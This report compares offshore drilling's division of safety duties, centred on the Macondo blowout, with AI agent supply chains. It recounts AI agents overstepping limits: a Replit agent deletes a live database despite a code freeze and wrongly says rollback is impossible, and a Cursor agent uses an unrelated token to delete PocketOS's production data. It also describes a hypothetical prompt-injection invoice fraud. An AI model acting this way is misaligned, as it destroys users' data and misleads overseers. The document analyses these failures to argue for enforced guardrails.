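# Who Owns the Hazard? Safety Responsibilities Between AI Model Providers, Orchestrators and Application Builders, and What Offshore and Process Industries Can Teach

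## The companies involved, the hazards they share and the gaps between them

When several companies work on one dangerous job, they have to settle who is responsible for each hazard. Work on offshore oil wells has long been split among companies. An oil company plans the well, another company owns the rig and employs most of the crew, and specialists supply the cement, drilling fluid and measurements. Many AI agents are also built by several companies. An agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps, such as sending an email or making a payment, with little human direction. One company trains the model, a second may supply the software that runs it as an agent, and a third may build the product that customers buy.

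Most AI agents depend on a few model providers. Nearly all of the 30 widely used agents surveyed in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) run on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. Buyers can also learn little about the safety of these agents. The index found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, and only four of the agents had their own safety evaluations.

The offshore drilling and chemical industries have had decades to work on shared hazards, and accidents to learn from, including the 2010 blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, which killed 11 people. Their vocabulary applies fairly well to AI.

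### Hazards, barriers and how much safety is enough

A hazard is a source of possible harm. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the example of water on a staircase. Risk combines the likelihood that a hazard will cause harm with the severity of that harm. Gas under pressure beneath the seabed is a hazard, and so is an agent's access to a bank account. In both cases, careful work lowers the risk but doesn't remove the hazard.

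A barrier is anything that prevents a hazard from causing harm or limits the harm. *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), 2014) describes several barriers in a well. Drillers fill the hole with mud, a heavy fluid whose weight holds back the oil and gas in the rock. They line the hole with steel casing and cement it in place. On the sea floor sits a blowout preventer, a stack of devices that can close off the well. If the pressure of the mud drops below the pressure in the rock, oil and gas enter the hole. Drillers call this a kick. A kick that nobody controls can become a blowout, the uncontrolled release of oil and gas.

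People are barriers too. CSB points out in the executive summary of *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) that the blowout preventer depended mainly on somebody noticing the kick and closing the preventer in time. An equipment list would show the preventer as one barrier, but in practice that barrier was a machine plus an attentive crew.

A company's safety management system is the set of arrangements it uses to find hazards and keep barriers working. It typically covers how the company analyzes hazards, carries out operations, handles changes and investigates incidents. The company also has to apply the system in practice. BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, both had rigorous corporate policies on risk, but CSB found that neither company ensured they were used at Macondo. Each company also brings its own system to the job, so somebody has to decide whose procedure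 governs which task. Oil companies and rig owners record these decisions in a "bridging document".

In Britain, a company must reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE takes the test from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The company weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may leave a measure out only if it shows that these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which would reject a measure that costs £30,000 a year and prevents harm worth an average of £20,000 a year. Under ALARP, the company may still have to adopt it. HSE sets no fixed ratio, but the larger the risk, the further costs must exceed benefits before a company can decline a measure. In HSE's own extreme examples, spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees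 is grossly disproportionate, but spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people clearly is not.

Most of the time nobody calculates anything. Inspectors compare a company's measures with recognised good practice. For a new technology there may be no such practice, and HSE then expects companies to follow whatever does apply and to argue the rest from first principles. Much of the work on AI agents is probably in that position. (The test grew up around injury and death, so applying it to stolen money is an analogy. In June 2025 HSE was also reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001.)

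Offshore, it also matters to distinguish personal safety hazards, such as slips, falls and dropped objects, from major accident hazards. Personal safety hazards hurt people often, but few at a time. Major accidents are rare but can kill many people or cause enormous damage at once. Engineers call the control of these larger hazards process safety or system safety. Success at controlling one kind of hazard is little evidence of success at controlling the other. CSB's third volume on Macondo, *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), reprints the safety figures that BP kept for the Gulf of Mexico in 2009, the year before the April 2010 blowout. They show no deaths, and a rate of zero for injuries that kept BP's own employees off work. The same sheet has no numbers for overdue plant inspections or completed assessments of major accident risk.

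An AI supplier could make the same mistake by counting everyday errors, such as misread totals, and treating a low count as proof that it is protected against a rare, deliberate attack.

### Who controls what on a well

The *operator* is the oil company that runs the lease and plans the well. At Macondo this was BP, which designed the well and specified how to drill, line and seal it. Its representatives on the rig, the well site leaders, coordinated the other companies. The *drilling contractor*, Transocean, owned the rig, supplied most of the crew and maintained the well control equipment. *Service companies* did specialised work. Halliburton designed and pumped the cement, its subsidiary Sperry Sun monitored the well data, and M-I SWACO ran the mud system. Cameron made the blowout preventer but had no direct contract with BP for it.

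Of the 126 people on board at the time of the blowout, 8 worked for BP, 79 for Transocean, 25 for other well service companies and 14 for the caterer, according to CSB's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016). Two of BP's eight were visiting managers.

The CSB divides risk the way the work is divided. The operator controls the risks that come from the well's design, and the drilling contractor has the most direct control over daily operations. The CSB's guiding principle is that whoever creates a risk, or has the most control over it, should manage it. This can be hard to apply because different companies tend to have the knowledge and the control. A US National Academies committee observed in *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) that contractors' staff operate the subsea equipment, while the operator knows the rock and how the well was built. A driller who sees an odd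 pressure reading may need both that knowledge and control of the equipment.

The split was partly a business decision. During the mergers of the 1990s, oil companies cut their technical staff, and many of those experts went to work for service companies and contractors. The National Academies committee concluded that only the operator is in a position to manage the safety of the whole system, but that relying on contractors has weakened its ability to do so. Both conclusions seem right, which is uncomfortable because no other company is in a position to take over.

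### Who controls what in an AI service

In an invented example, a small firm sells an agent that pays suppliers' invoices for small hospitals. The firm runs the agent on a platform rented from a second company, and the platform sends requests to a model that a third company trained. The company that trained the model is the *model provider*. The platform company is the *orchestrator*, whose software manages the agent's instructions, memory, tools and permissions. The small firm is the *application builder*, and the hospital, which uses the product in its own work, is the *deployer*.

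Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the steps by which such a system works. Applied to an invoice, they run roughly as follows:

1. The orchestrator's software combines the text of the invoice with the builder's instructions and a list of available tools, one of which makes bank payments. It sends all this to the model.
2. The model, which has no memory of earlier requests, returns text proposing a next step, say a payment of £4,200 to a certain account.
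3. The software accepts or refuses the proposal. If it accepts, it calls the payment tool, which applies its own access controls.
4. The result goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the agent has finished.

The main hazard is text that a fraudster has hidden in the invoice, such as a notice that the supplier has changed banks, with a new account number. If it is in white letters on a white page, a clerk would never see it, but the model receives it in the same stream as its genuine instructions and may act on it. This attack is known as prompt injection. A single fraudulent payment is a nuisance, but the hazard is more like a blowout than a wet staircase, because a fraudster who sends the same hidden text to every hospital using the agent could rob many of them through one weakness.

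| Party | Can change | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's training and the release of new versions | The model's test results and known weaknesses | That hospitals use the model to pay invoices |
| Orchestrator | How the software combines text, which tools it calls, which permissions it enforces | Traffic between the model and the tools | Whether a payment is normal for this hospital |
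| Application builder | The agent's instructions, its payment limits, the approval screen | How customers use the product | How the provider trained the model |
| Deployer | Its list of suppliers, its bank's limits, who approves payments | Invoices and bank statements | Nearly everything upstream |

The pattern in the table is general, and no organisation in the chain has all the relevant information. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that developers know their models' limitations but not how the models will eventually be used. The firms in the middle adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs, often with less technical skill than the developer. The organisation at the end knows its own work best but may not know about faults that others found earlier.

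Orchestrators deserve close attention because they control what the customer sees, which tools get the work and which substitutes take over, as Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) observe in *Redrawing the AI Map*. Yet the customer can remain responsible for the outcome even when the work moves to an orchestrator's platform.

Industry groups have begun to divide the duties. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) spreads 247 control objectives across five roles: the four above, under slightly different names, and the cloud company that supplies the computers. A framework from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) separates agent platforms, application developers and data providers. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) makes the application builder responsible for controls within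 its own infrastructure and products. This is a sensible starting point, but a hazard such as hidden text in an invoice passes through every company's infrastructure.

One company may fill several of these roles. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) note in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that some firms supply infrastructure, models and finished products at once. A model provider that sells its own invoice agent would also be the orchestrator and application builder. Fewer contracts would then separate the people who know about a weakness from the people who can fix it, though people in different departments of one company can also fail to talk to each other.

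Burgess concludes from the sequence of steps that responsibility lies downstream, with whoever receives something and is free to refuse it. The agent's software need not act on the model's reply, so the agent's owner bears the ultimate responsibility for what the agent does, and the end user bears the final responsibility for using the service. This reasoning works well for identifying who could have stopped a payment, but less well for deciding who should answer for it, because refusing something sensibly requires knowing what is wrong with it. The hospital can decline to buy the agent, but it cannot reject a sentence it has no means of seeing. Reed and colleagues object on similar grounds to placing the whole burden on any one party, which would then be liable for matters outside its knowledge and control.

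### Four kinds of responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a hazard for which no party is both answerable and able to act. Scholars of computing have long warned of a "many hands" problem, in which blame shifts from one contributor to the next or disappears, and Hopkins and colleagues apply this idea to AI supply chains. The term "responsibility gap" covers several different failures that need different remedies. For example, naming an owner does little good if the owner never hears about the danger.

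An *unassigned hazard* is one that nobody has been made responsible for. The builder's contract with the orchestrator might cover outages and data protection, while the hospital's finance policy covers invoices that clerks read. Neither covers text that only a machine reads. A hazard that was once assigned can also become unassigned. Suppose the hospital's accounts office always telephoned a supplier before changing the supplier's bank details. When the agent takes over, that rule becomes one line in its instructions, and a later edit deletes it. Hydari and Muzaffar use the term "rule debt" for the accumulated burden of such rules, which have no formal owner, version history or test record.

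In a *mutual assumption*, every company knows about the hazard but thinks another company controls it. The builder assumes that the model provider has trained the model to ignore hidden instructions. The provider assumes that builders remove hidden text before sending an invoice to the model, or make a person approve each new account. This gap is harder to spot in advance because each company's list of hazards looks complete, and it tends to come to light in the dispute after an incident. CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026) describes how such disputes usually go: the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider points to its customer, and the application team cites the model's limitations. According to Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026), AI vendors also often class attacks as "social engineering" or user misuse, which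 hands the problem back to the customer.

*Stranded knowledge* is knowledge that does not reach the party who needs it. For example, a model provider's testers might find that a new version obeys hidden text more often than the old one, but record the result only internally. The builder could have lowered the agent's payment limit the same day, but does not know there is a reason to. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a user may be unaware of a risk from up the chain: suppliers withhold what they know, probably for commercial reasons; a supplier may not realise that it has created a risk; or the risk may arise only when several companies' components work together. Only the first is strictly a failure to pass on knowledge. Better notices would not fix the other two, which require someone to test the assembled system.

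Finally, *duty and control can belong to different parties*. The hospital may have signed terms that make it answerable for every payment, although it cannot alter the model, the platform or the way either handles hidden text. The orchestrator could hold all first payments to unfamiliar accounts with a single setting, but it may have no contract with the hospital and no duty to use that setting. Adding a human approver does not necessarily solve the problem. Computer Weekly reports a warning from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority that people tend to over-trust an automated system that has performed reliably in the past. And if the approval screen shows the supplier's name and the amount but not the account number, even a vigilant clerk lacks the information needed to check the payment properly, despite having a duty to do so.

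## The Macondo blowout and the joint safety document that left it out

BP's Macondo well, about 50 miles off Louisiana, blew out on the evening of 20 April 2010. The crew of the rig Deepwater Horizon had finished drilling, had found oil and gas, and were plugging the well so that a production facility could tap it later. Eleven people died. Nine worked for Transocean, the drilling contractor, and two for M-I SWACO, which ran the mud system, according to the Washington Examiner's *The 11 workers who died on the Deepwater Horizon* (2012). None of them worked for BP, which had only a few of the 126 people aboard. The rig sank two days later, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Deepwater Horizon* web page.

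BP and Transocean had signed a joint document to reconcile their safety procedures. It covered falls, protective equipment and diving, but not blowouts. The evidence on whether this omission caused the accident is mixed.

### How the crew lost control of the well

Halliburton had pumped cement into the bottom of the well as a barrier to the oil and gas. The cement didn't seal them off, but nobody on the rig knew. A Halliburton engineer had emailed colleagues that the job "went well", and a BP engineer had praised the cement team.

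The crew ran a negative pressure test to check the seal. In this test, the crew replaces some of the heavy mud with seawater, so the fluid in the well may be too light to hold back the oil and gas. They then close the blowout preventer, release the pressure trapped below it and watch. If the cement is sound, nothing flows and the pressure stays at zero. If the pressure builds up again, something may be leaking in.

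That same morning, a BP well site leader and a BP drilling engineer each called a fluids specialist from M-I SWACO, who wrote a procedure for pumping the mud and seawater. The specialist had only a general knowledge of negative tests, and the procedure told the crew to do one without giving any details. CSB found that nobody effectively checked the procedure before the crew received it. The rig also had no settled method for the test, since crews aboard had used at least six different procedures since August 2007.

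BP's staff on shore had also chosen an unusual "spacer", the fluid that keeps mud and seawater apart. It was leftover material designed to plug cracks in rock. BP could discharge it into the sea if it had first been run through the well, which avoided paying to dispose of it on land. BP had neither tested it for this use nor assessed the risks. The crew meant to push all of it above the blowout preventer, but the procedure assumed that the pumps were 96.1% efficient when they were only about 90% efficient. Some of the spacer stayed below the preventer and probably clogged the kill line, a pipe that runs from the preventer to the rig.

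The pressure in the drillpipe could have warned them. At this stage it should equal the pressure of the mud and spacer outside the pipe minus the pressure of the seawater inside it. Each is the height of the fluid in feet, times its density in pounds per gallon, times 0.052 to convert the result to pounds per square inch (psi):

- Mud: 3,746 × 14.2 × 0.052 = 2,766 psi
- Spacer: 1,255 × 16 × 0.052 = 1,044 psi
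- Seawater: 5,001 × 8.55 × 0.052 = 2,223 psi

The expected reading was therefore about 1,600 psi, but the gauge showed 2,300. Nobody had given the crew the expected figure, so they had no particular reason to find 2,300 odd.

The test began at about 5 p.m. and lasted three hours. The crew observed pressure or flow four times, and each time the drillpipe pressure rose again afterwards. Partway through, they switched to watching the kill line, the method given in the drilling permit, and saw no flow for 30 minutes. Both pipes led to the same closed-off section of the well, so their readings should have matched. A Transocean supervisor reportedly attributed the drillpipe pressure to the weight of heavy fluid above the preventer pressing on the fluid beneath it. Investigators later found no support for this theory. Witnesses dispute who believed it at the time, but the crew and BP's well site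 leaders went ahead as though the well were sealed.

The crew then opened the preventer and began using seawater to replace the mud in the riser, the wide pipe between the sea floor and the rig. As the mud came out, oil and gas flowed up the well for almost an hour before anyone noticed. Transocean's drillers were monitoring the well from a cabin on the drill floor, and a Sperry Sun employee was monitoring it from a shack a flight of stairs away.

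By the time mud burst onto the deck, gas had passed the blowout preventer. The crew directed the flow into a separator on the rig and closed the preventer, but the separator overflowed within about a minute. The gas exploded nine minutes after the first mud appeared. According to the CSB, the explosion probably triggered an emergency system for cutting the drillpipe and sealing the well, but the pipe had buckled and the blades could not close fully.

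### What the joint document covered

Under their 1998 contract, BP and Transocean agreed that Transocean's safety management system would govern drilling on the Deepwater Horizon, and that a bridging document would cover anything BP wanted done differently. The document is dated 8 September 2008, 13 months before drilling began at Macondo. Its title names BP's Gulf of Mexico business and Transocean's North American one, not any particular well.

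Senior managers from both companies signed it. It ran to five pages, and at its heart was a table of six topics:

- Fall protection
- Personal protective equipment
- Travel
- General safe work practices
- Incident reporting
- Diving

The CSB classes five of these as personal safety. Incident reporting can also cover major hazards, but only if people learn from the reports rather than just counting them. The document contained nothing on controlling the well, such as how to run a pressure test or when to close the blowout preventer.

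BP's additional requirements dealt mostly with things like life vests, respirators and secondary fall protection. Two went a little further, requiring the companies to do a formal assessment before anyone worked more than 28 days in a row, and Transocean to lead an investigation of each serious incident, with BP's support, within 30 days. Even so, most of the incidents that counted as serious were injuries. The companies had revised the document four times, covering subjects such as scaffolding, electrical safety and who kept the master copy.

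They had also agreed to form a joint steering team that would meet every quarter and resolve gaps between their safety programmes. They listed the team's members by position, but set no date for forming it and no goals for reviewing the safety of well operations.

A month after the date on the document, BP issued drilling rules that required a bridging document on well control, but the September version stayed in place. The companies had another chance to update it in September 2009, when they amended the rig contract. By then BP had a new company-wide safety system, written after an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. The new system was much stronger on major accidents, but the amendment incorporated the old one. An attachment required risks to be reduced to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and major accident hazards to be assessed, but only from 18 September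 2010, about five months after the blowout.

### What BP had ready and did not use

BP had a better way of dividing the work. In May 2008, its drilling managers for the Gulf saw a presentation on how to involve contractors in controlling major hazards. BP would go through its existing "bowties", diagrams that show the barriers between a hazard and a possible accident, with each contractor and look for missing hazards and barriers. The two companies would then separate the barriers that BP controlled, directly or through a contract, from those that the contractor controlled. A matrix would record who did each task, and each company would have to show how it managed its own barriers. BP's wells team would still have ultimate responsibility for the risk.

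The CSB found little evidence that BP pursued the idea with contractors. BP did not officially introduce bowties internally until January 2010, and no document shows that either company used bowties or divided up the barriers at Macondo.

In June 2008, BP also issued a method for studying major accident risk. Staff were to estimate the likelihood and harm of the worst accidents, check the controls against them, and keep reducing the risk. When contractors did the work, BP was to try to study the risk jointly with them. In January 2010, BP ranked blowouts as one of its two largest risks in Gulf drilling and put the Deepwater Horizon in the high-risk category. But it applied the method only to rigs it owned. It then owned only one drilling rig in the Gulf, and most of its blowout risk was on rigs it hired.

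A joint study could have brought out useful knowledge that Transocean already had. Transocean's review of its well control events in 2009 called sudden releases of gas from the riser "the biggest concern". It recommended that crews treat every sign of a kick as real and shut in the well quickly. The bridging document gave nobody the job of passing this on.

For Macondo, BP relied on a register designed mainly for commercial risks. The team rated the impact of losing control of the well as medium, with a cost of $1–3 million, apparently because they were thinking of problems such as a hole lost to a stuck pipe. BP required further precautions against medium risks only "where cost beneficial". This was an ordinary cost-benefit test, although BP's own policy called for reducing risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Transocean's 2004 assessment rated a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon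 as unlikely because the rig had never had one.

In February 2010, two months before the accident, a BP team examined the bridging documents in use on contractors' rigs and found most of them outdated or poorly understood. It also found that many contractors' supervisors did not understand their own companies' safety systems well. The second finding is arguably worse, because a bridging document does little to help someone who doesn't know the procedures it refers to.

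### Would a better document have changed the crew's decisions?

In the executive summary of its investigation, CSB concludes that the relationship between BP and Transocean led to vague safety roles, which affected both human performance and the management of major accident risk. The pressure test could be an example. BP's engineers knew the plan for the well, an M-I SWACO specialist wrote the pumping procedure, and Transocean's crew carried it out, but nobody had the task of telling the crew what reading to expect. The crew was in much the same position as a clerk who must approve an AI agent's payment on a screen that omits the account number.

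Other inquiries put more weight on engineering and on the crew. The U.S. Coast Guard and the offshore regulator divided a joint investigation between them. The Coast Guard volume blames "numerous systems deficiencies", along with acts and omissions by Transocean and its crew. This emphasis partly reflects the volume's scope, which was the explosions, fire, evacuation and sinking, and the safety systems of the rig and its owner.

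The regulator's volume covered the well. According to EHS Today's *Deepwater Horizon Joint Investigation Team Concludes BP, Transocean and Halliburton Violated Safety Regulations*, investigators criticised decisions that saved money and increased risk without a formal risk assessment. Among the decisions they listed as contrary to BP's own guidance on reducing risk were three about the cement:

- How many centralizers to use. These devices hold the steel casing in the middle of the hole so that cement can spread evenly around it.
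- Not to run an evaluation of the cement afterwards.
- Not to circulate the mud all the way up from the bottom of the well beforehand.

A document between BP and Transocean would hardly have touched these decisions, since the cement job was mainly a matter between BP and Halliburton.

CSB notes that BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* (2010) and the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling both called for more technical training. CSB also objects to inquiries that described the warning signs as obvious. Investigators identified many of those signs by modelling the well afterwards, knowing the outcome, whereas no one on the rig had all the information.

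Some of this disagreement is about emphasis. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board says in the overview of its investigation that it generally left aside issues that earlier reports had covered well, and concentrated on subjects such as organisation and regulation. Its focus on the boundary is therefore weak evidence that the boundary mattered more than the cement. On the other hand, CSB had company records released from 2013 onwards and testimony from a 2016 trial, which the earlier inquiries lacked. (In court, a judge put 67% of the responsibility on BP, 30% on Transocean and 3% on Halliburton, as the Houma Times' *Plaintiffs eye dollars from $1.1B Halliburton settlement* reported.)

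A better document might not have been enough. BP's well site leaders discussed the odd pressure with Transocean's supervisors for much of the evening during the test. The CSB attributes their decision to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. The crew had regained control of this well several times before, and an earlier pressure test, which checked the casing but not the cement at the bottom, had succeeded that day. The supervisor who reportedly offered the explanation for the pressure was widely respected. BP's night-shift leader had taken part in about 50 negative tests and could not recall one that had failed.

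One of the worst breakdowns in communication was inside BP, so no agreement with Transocean would have fixed it. The day and night leaders changed shifts at about 6 p.m., in the middle of the test, and came away with different understandings of it. The night leader later testified that the missing information would probably have changed the decisions made that night.

Both companies also had rules that nobody applied. Transocean's policy called for written standing instructions to the driller, which could have drawn attention to the point at which only one barrier remained. Transocean did not enforce it, according to CSB. Its well control handbook did deal with gas in the riser, but told crews to send the flow overboard and then added that they could use the separator instead. A document can cover the right hazard and still leave a driller to make the hard choice in a few minutes. (CSB doubts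 that the equipment would have coped even if the crew had sent everything overboard.)

Poor bridging documents were common and blowouts are rare, so a bad document at most makes an accident somewhat more likely. BP's team had found poor documents across its contracted rigs, and regulators who audited 11 North Sea rigs in 2012 and 2013 again found bridging documents that left roles unclear.

It helps to take the failures one at a time. The last column below is a judgement, since nobody can rerun the evening.

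| What went wrong | Companies most involved | Could a better BP–Transocean document have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The cement did not seal the well | BP, Halliburton | Hardly |
| Spacer probably clogged the kill line | BP, M-I SWACO, Transocean | Possibly, by requiring a risk assessment of unusual fluids |
| The crew had no expected pressure reading | BP, M-I SWACO, Transocean | Probably, by making someone supply it |
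| Supervisors explained away the drillpipe pressure | Transocean, BP | Perhaps, by setting a limit that nobody on the rig could argue with |
| Nobody noticed the flow for almost an hour | Transocean, Sperry Sun | Slightly, since both already had the job of watching |
| The drillpipe buckled inside the preventer | Transocean, Cameron | No |

The most likely improvement is in the pressure test. A general agreement signed in 2008 could not have included the 1,600 psi figure, because that depended on the final well plan. But it could have required BP to supply an expected reading and an upper limit before every such test, and named the person with authority to accept the result. BP's matrix was a natural place to record both duties. Adding "well control" as a seventh topic, with only a reference to Transocean's handbook, would probably have changed nothing.

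With the right figure, a reading 700 psi too high would have suggested to the crew that the spacer was in the wrong place, though not directly that the cement had failed. They might then have pumped the spacer clear of the kill line and started again. The open line would probably have shown the same rising pressure as the drillpipe, which the supervisors would have found much harder to explain away.

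## AI failures that arise between suppliers

In July 2025 and again in April 2026, an AI agent deleted a company's live database without being asked. In both cases, one company had trained the model and another had built the agent around it. In the 2026 case, a third company hosted the database. Both customers got their data back, so the harm was tiny compared with Macondo's. The cases are still useful because the people involved described them in detail, including which company controlled which barrier. Their accounts call for some caution because they come from customers and suppliers with reputations to protect, not an independent investigator like the CSB.

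### The freeze that Replit's customer could not enforce

Replit sells a service in which users describe the software they want in plain language and an AI agent writes the code. Replit also runs the finished app. In May 2025 it announced that the agent now ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 (Replit, 2025), which made Anthropic the model provider and Replit the orchestrator. The application builder was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, who was trying out the service.

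After nine days of work, the agent deleted a live database of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change, and had repeated the order many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters. The model received these instructions only as text, and Replit's service had no setting to enforce a freeze.

The agent could reach the live records because the app used one database for both testing and real data. Lemkin had never imagined that the two would share a database. In its account, SaaStr asks "Our fault?" at this point but doesn't quite answer.

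Two barriers were missing, a separate test database and a software-enforced freeze, and only Replit could have supplied either. Lemkin had the duty to look after the data and knew that the agent might change things, which is why there was a freeze. This is mainly a case of duty and control belonging to different parties. There may also have been a mutual assumption, since Lemkin assumed that Replit kept test data apart from live data, but it is less clear what Replit assumed about its customers.

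The agent also lacked Replit's knowledge of how to undo the damage. When Lemkin, the customer, asked about recovering the data, the agent replied that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, would not work. That was false, and Lemkin recovered the data by hand. SaaStr points out that the agent had no access to Replit's own documentation on backups.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025). He announced automatic separation of test and live databases, better rollback, and a mode that lets customers plan with the agent without risking their code. In its release notes for 1 August, Replit (2025) added that the agent could now consult the documentation. None of the announced repairs involved the model, and Fortune's article includes no comment from Anthropic. SaaStr welcomed the changes but noted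 that a planning mode still would not enforce a freeze.

The supply chain now includes another company, Neon. According to Replit's current documentation, Neon hosts customers' live databases, while Replit keeps test databases on its own infrastructure.

### The key that opened too much

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. In April 2026 it was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. It kept its database with Railway, a hosting company. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

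1. The agent was working in "staging", a test copy of the system, when it ran into a mismatch between login credentials.
2. It looked for another credential and found one in an unrelated file. This was an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for software. PocketOS had created it to manage web domains.
3. The agent used the token to send Railway a single request to delete a volume, which is a unit of storage.
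4. The volume held the live database. Railway's system deleted it at once, along with the backups stored in the same volume.

The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and began rebuilding the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the data was recoverable because the company keeps separate "disaster backups" off site, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on screen. Once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and Crane were in touch, the restoration took 30 minutes, according to Leib (2026), in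 *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. As with Replit, the supplier could recover the data, but the customer spent a day or two not knowing that.

Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when the company got its data back (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026).

| Company | What it controlled | What it said afterwards |
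|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model's training | Nothing that Tom's Hardware had seen |
| Cursor | Which commands the agent could run without a person's approval | Nothing that Tom's Hardware had seen |
| Railway | What a token allowed, how quickly a deletion took effect, where backups sat | Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a full-access token and an old part of the API that lacked a delay |
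| PocketOS | Where it kept the token, its rules for the agent, any backups outside Railway | Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups, and left the model's share for a later article |

PocketOS builds applications, but in this incident it was using someone else's finished agent, so the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such failures, lists it as the deployer. Railway is harder to classify because it owned the system that the agent damaged but did not make the model, the agent or the application. Its role is closest to that of the cloud company in the Cloud Security Alliance's five-role scheme.

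Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit a token's access. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource, so any token could do anything. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered several levels of access, including tokens for a single project, and that PocketOS's token had the broadest level. *Empty Pockets*, a commentary on the case by the software humour site The Daily WTF, suggests that each was partly right. A customer could limit a token to one project and environment, but not to one kind of action, so a token that could change domain settings in the live system could also delete the live data. Limiting tokens to one project and environment would have reduced the danger from some stray tokens, but probably not from this one.

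The clearest missing barrier was a delay before deletion. Railway already gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it, but deletions requested through its API, the interface that other software uses, took effect immediately. Abdelwahab explains that customers' automated scripts relied on the API to carry out requests as given. Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that API deletions now have the same 48-hour window.

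Of the four kinds of gap, this looks most like a mutual assumption. Crane told ABC News, "I thought we were protected." PocketOS had given the agent safety rules, and Cursor's documentation, as Crane quotes it, described guardrails that can stop commands that would damage live systems. Railway's API treated any request with a valid token as intended by the customer. Cursor has said so little that it is hard to know whether its guardrails were switched on or were meant to cover another company's API. There was also some stranded knowledge, because Railway knew how much the token allowed, but Crane says the page for creating one gave no warning. Abdelwahab concedes that the page did not make the right choice obvious.

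Crane relies heavily on the agent's "confession", a passage it generated afterwards listing the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence about the cause because the model produced it on request, and the Replit agent's statement that a rollback was impossible shows that such text can sound confident and be wrong. The request to Railway is much better evidence because both companies describe it the same way.

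Crane's main proposal is that the systems that carry out a model's commands must enforce the limits on it, because instructions to the model are only advice. For example, a hosting company could ask a person to approve a deletion by email or text message, a step that an agent could not complete by itself. The proposal doesn't depend on the confession, and Lemkin's eleven warnings also support it.

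### What tests of separate parts miss

Both agents caused damage through a combination of components. Without a Railway token on the machine, the same deletion request from Claude Opus 4.6 would have had no effect. Testing the model alone would not reveal the danger, nor would testing Railway's API with scripts that work as intended.

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) calls this kind of build-up a cascade and illustrates it with a hypothetical company's mental health chatbot. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A second company's AI service reads all this and classifies it as a crisis. The chatbot's server then passes a crisis plan to a language model, which writes a therapeutic reply. The employee ends up with a formal report on file, even though each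 component has done roughly what its maker intended.

Agents make cascades harder to predict because they can choose their tools while they work. Nobody at PocketOS had planned for the agent to use a domain-management token during a staging task. Neumann and Singh add that publishing a model's internals would only partly help, since the software around the model can remain hidden. Their argument is persuasive but rests on examples. They don't measure how much a model's safety varies with the agent software, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

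There is better evidence on how little companies disclose about assembled agents. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, researchers collected 45 facts about each of 30 agents from public sources, with a cut-off at the end of 2025. They did not test the agents themselves. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four agents' developers made substantive comments. The researchers found nothing for 17% of all the entries. Safety entries were blank far more often, and the share varied by type of agent:

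- Business workflow agents: 66%
- Browser agents: 60%
- Chat agents: 44%

Workflow agents have the worst disclosure, and responsibility for them is likely to be the most divided because they most often let customers choose among several companies' models.

ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use were the only agents with their own published safety evaluations, and each was built by the company that trained its model. The index documented outside testing for only three agents, all made by OpenAI or Anthropic and also built on their makers' own models.

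The index is almost a year old, and a company may test an agent without publishing the results. Having one company in charge also doesn't prevent problems. ChatGPT and Claude Code were among the eight of 30 agents with known incidents or reported security concerns. But a business choosing a product assembled from several suppliers' parts had almost no published tests of the complete product to consult.

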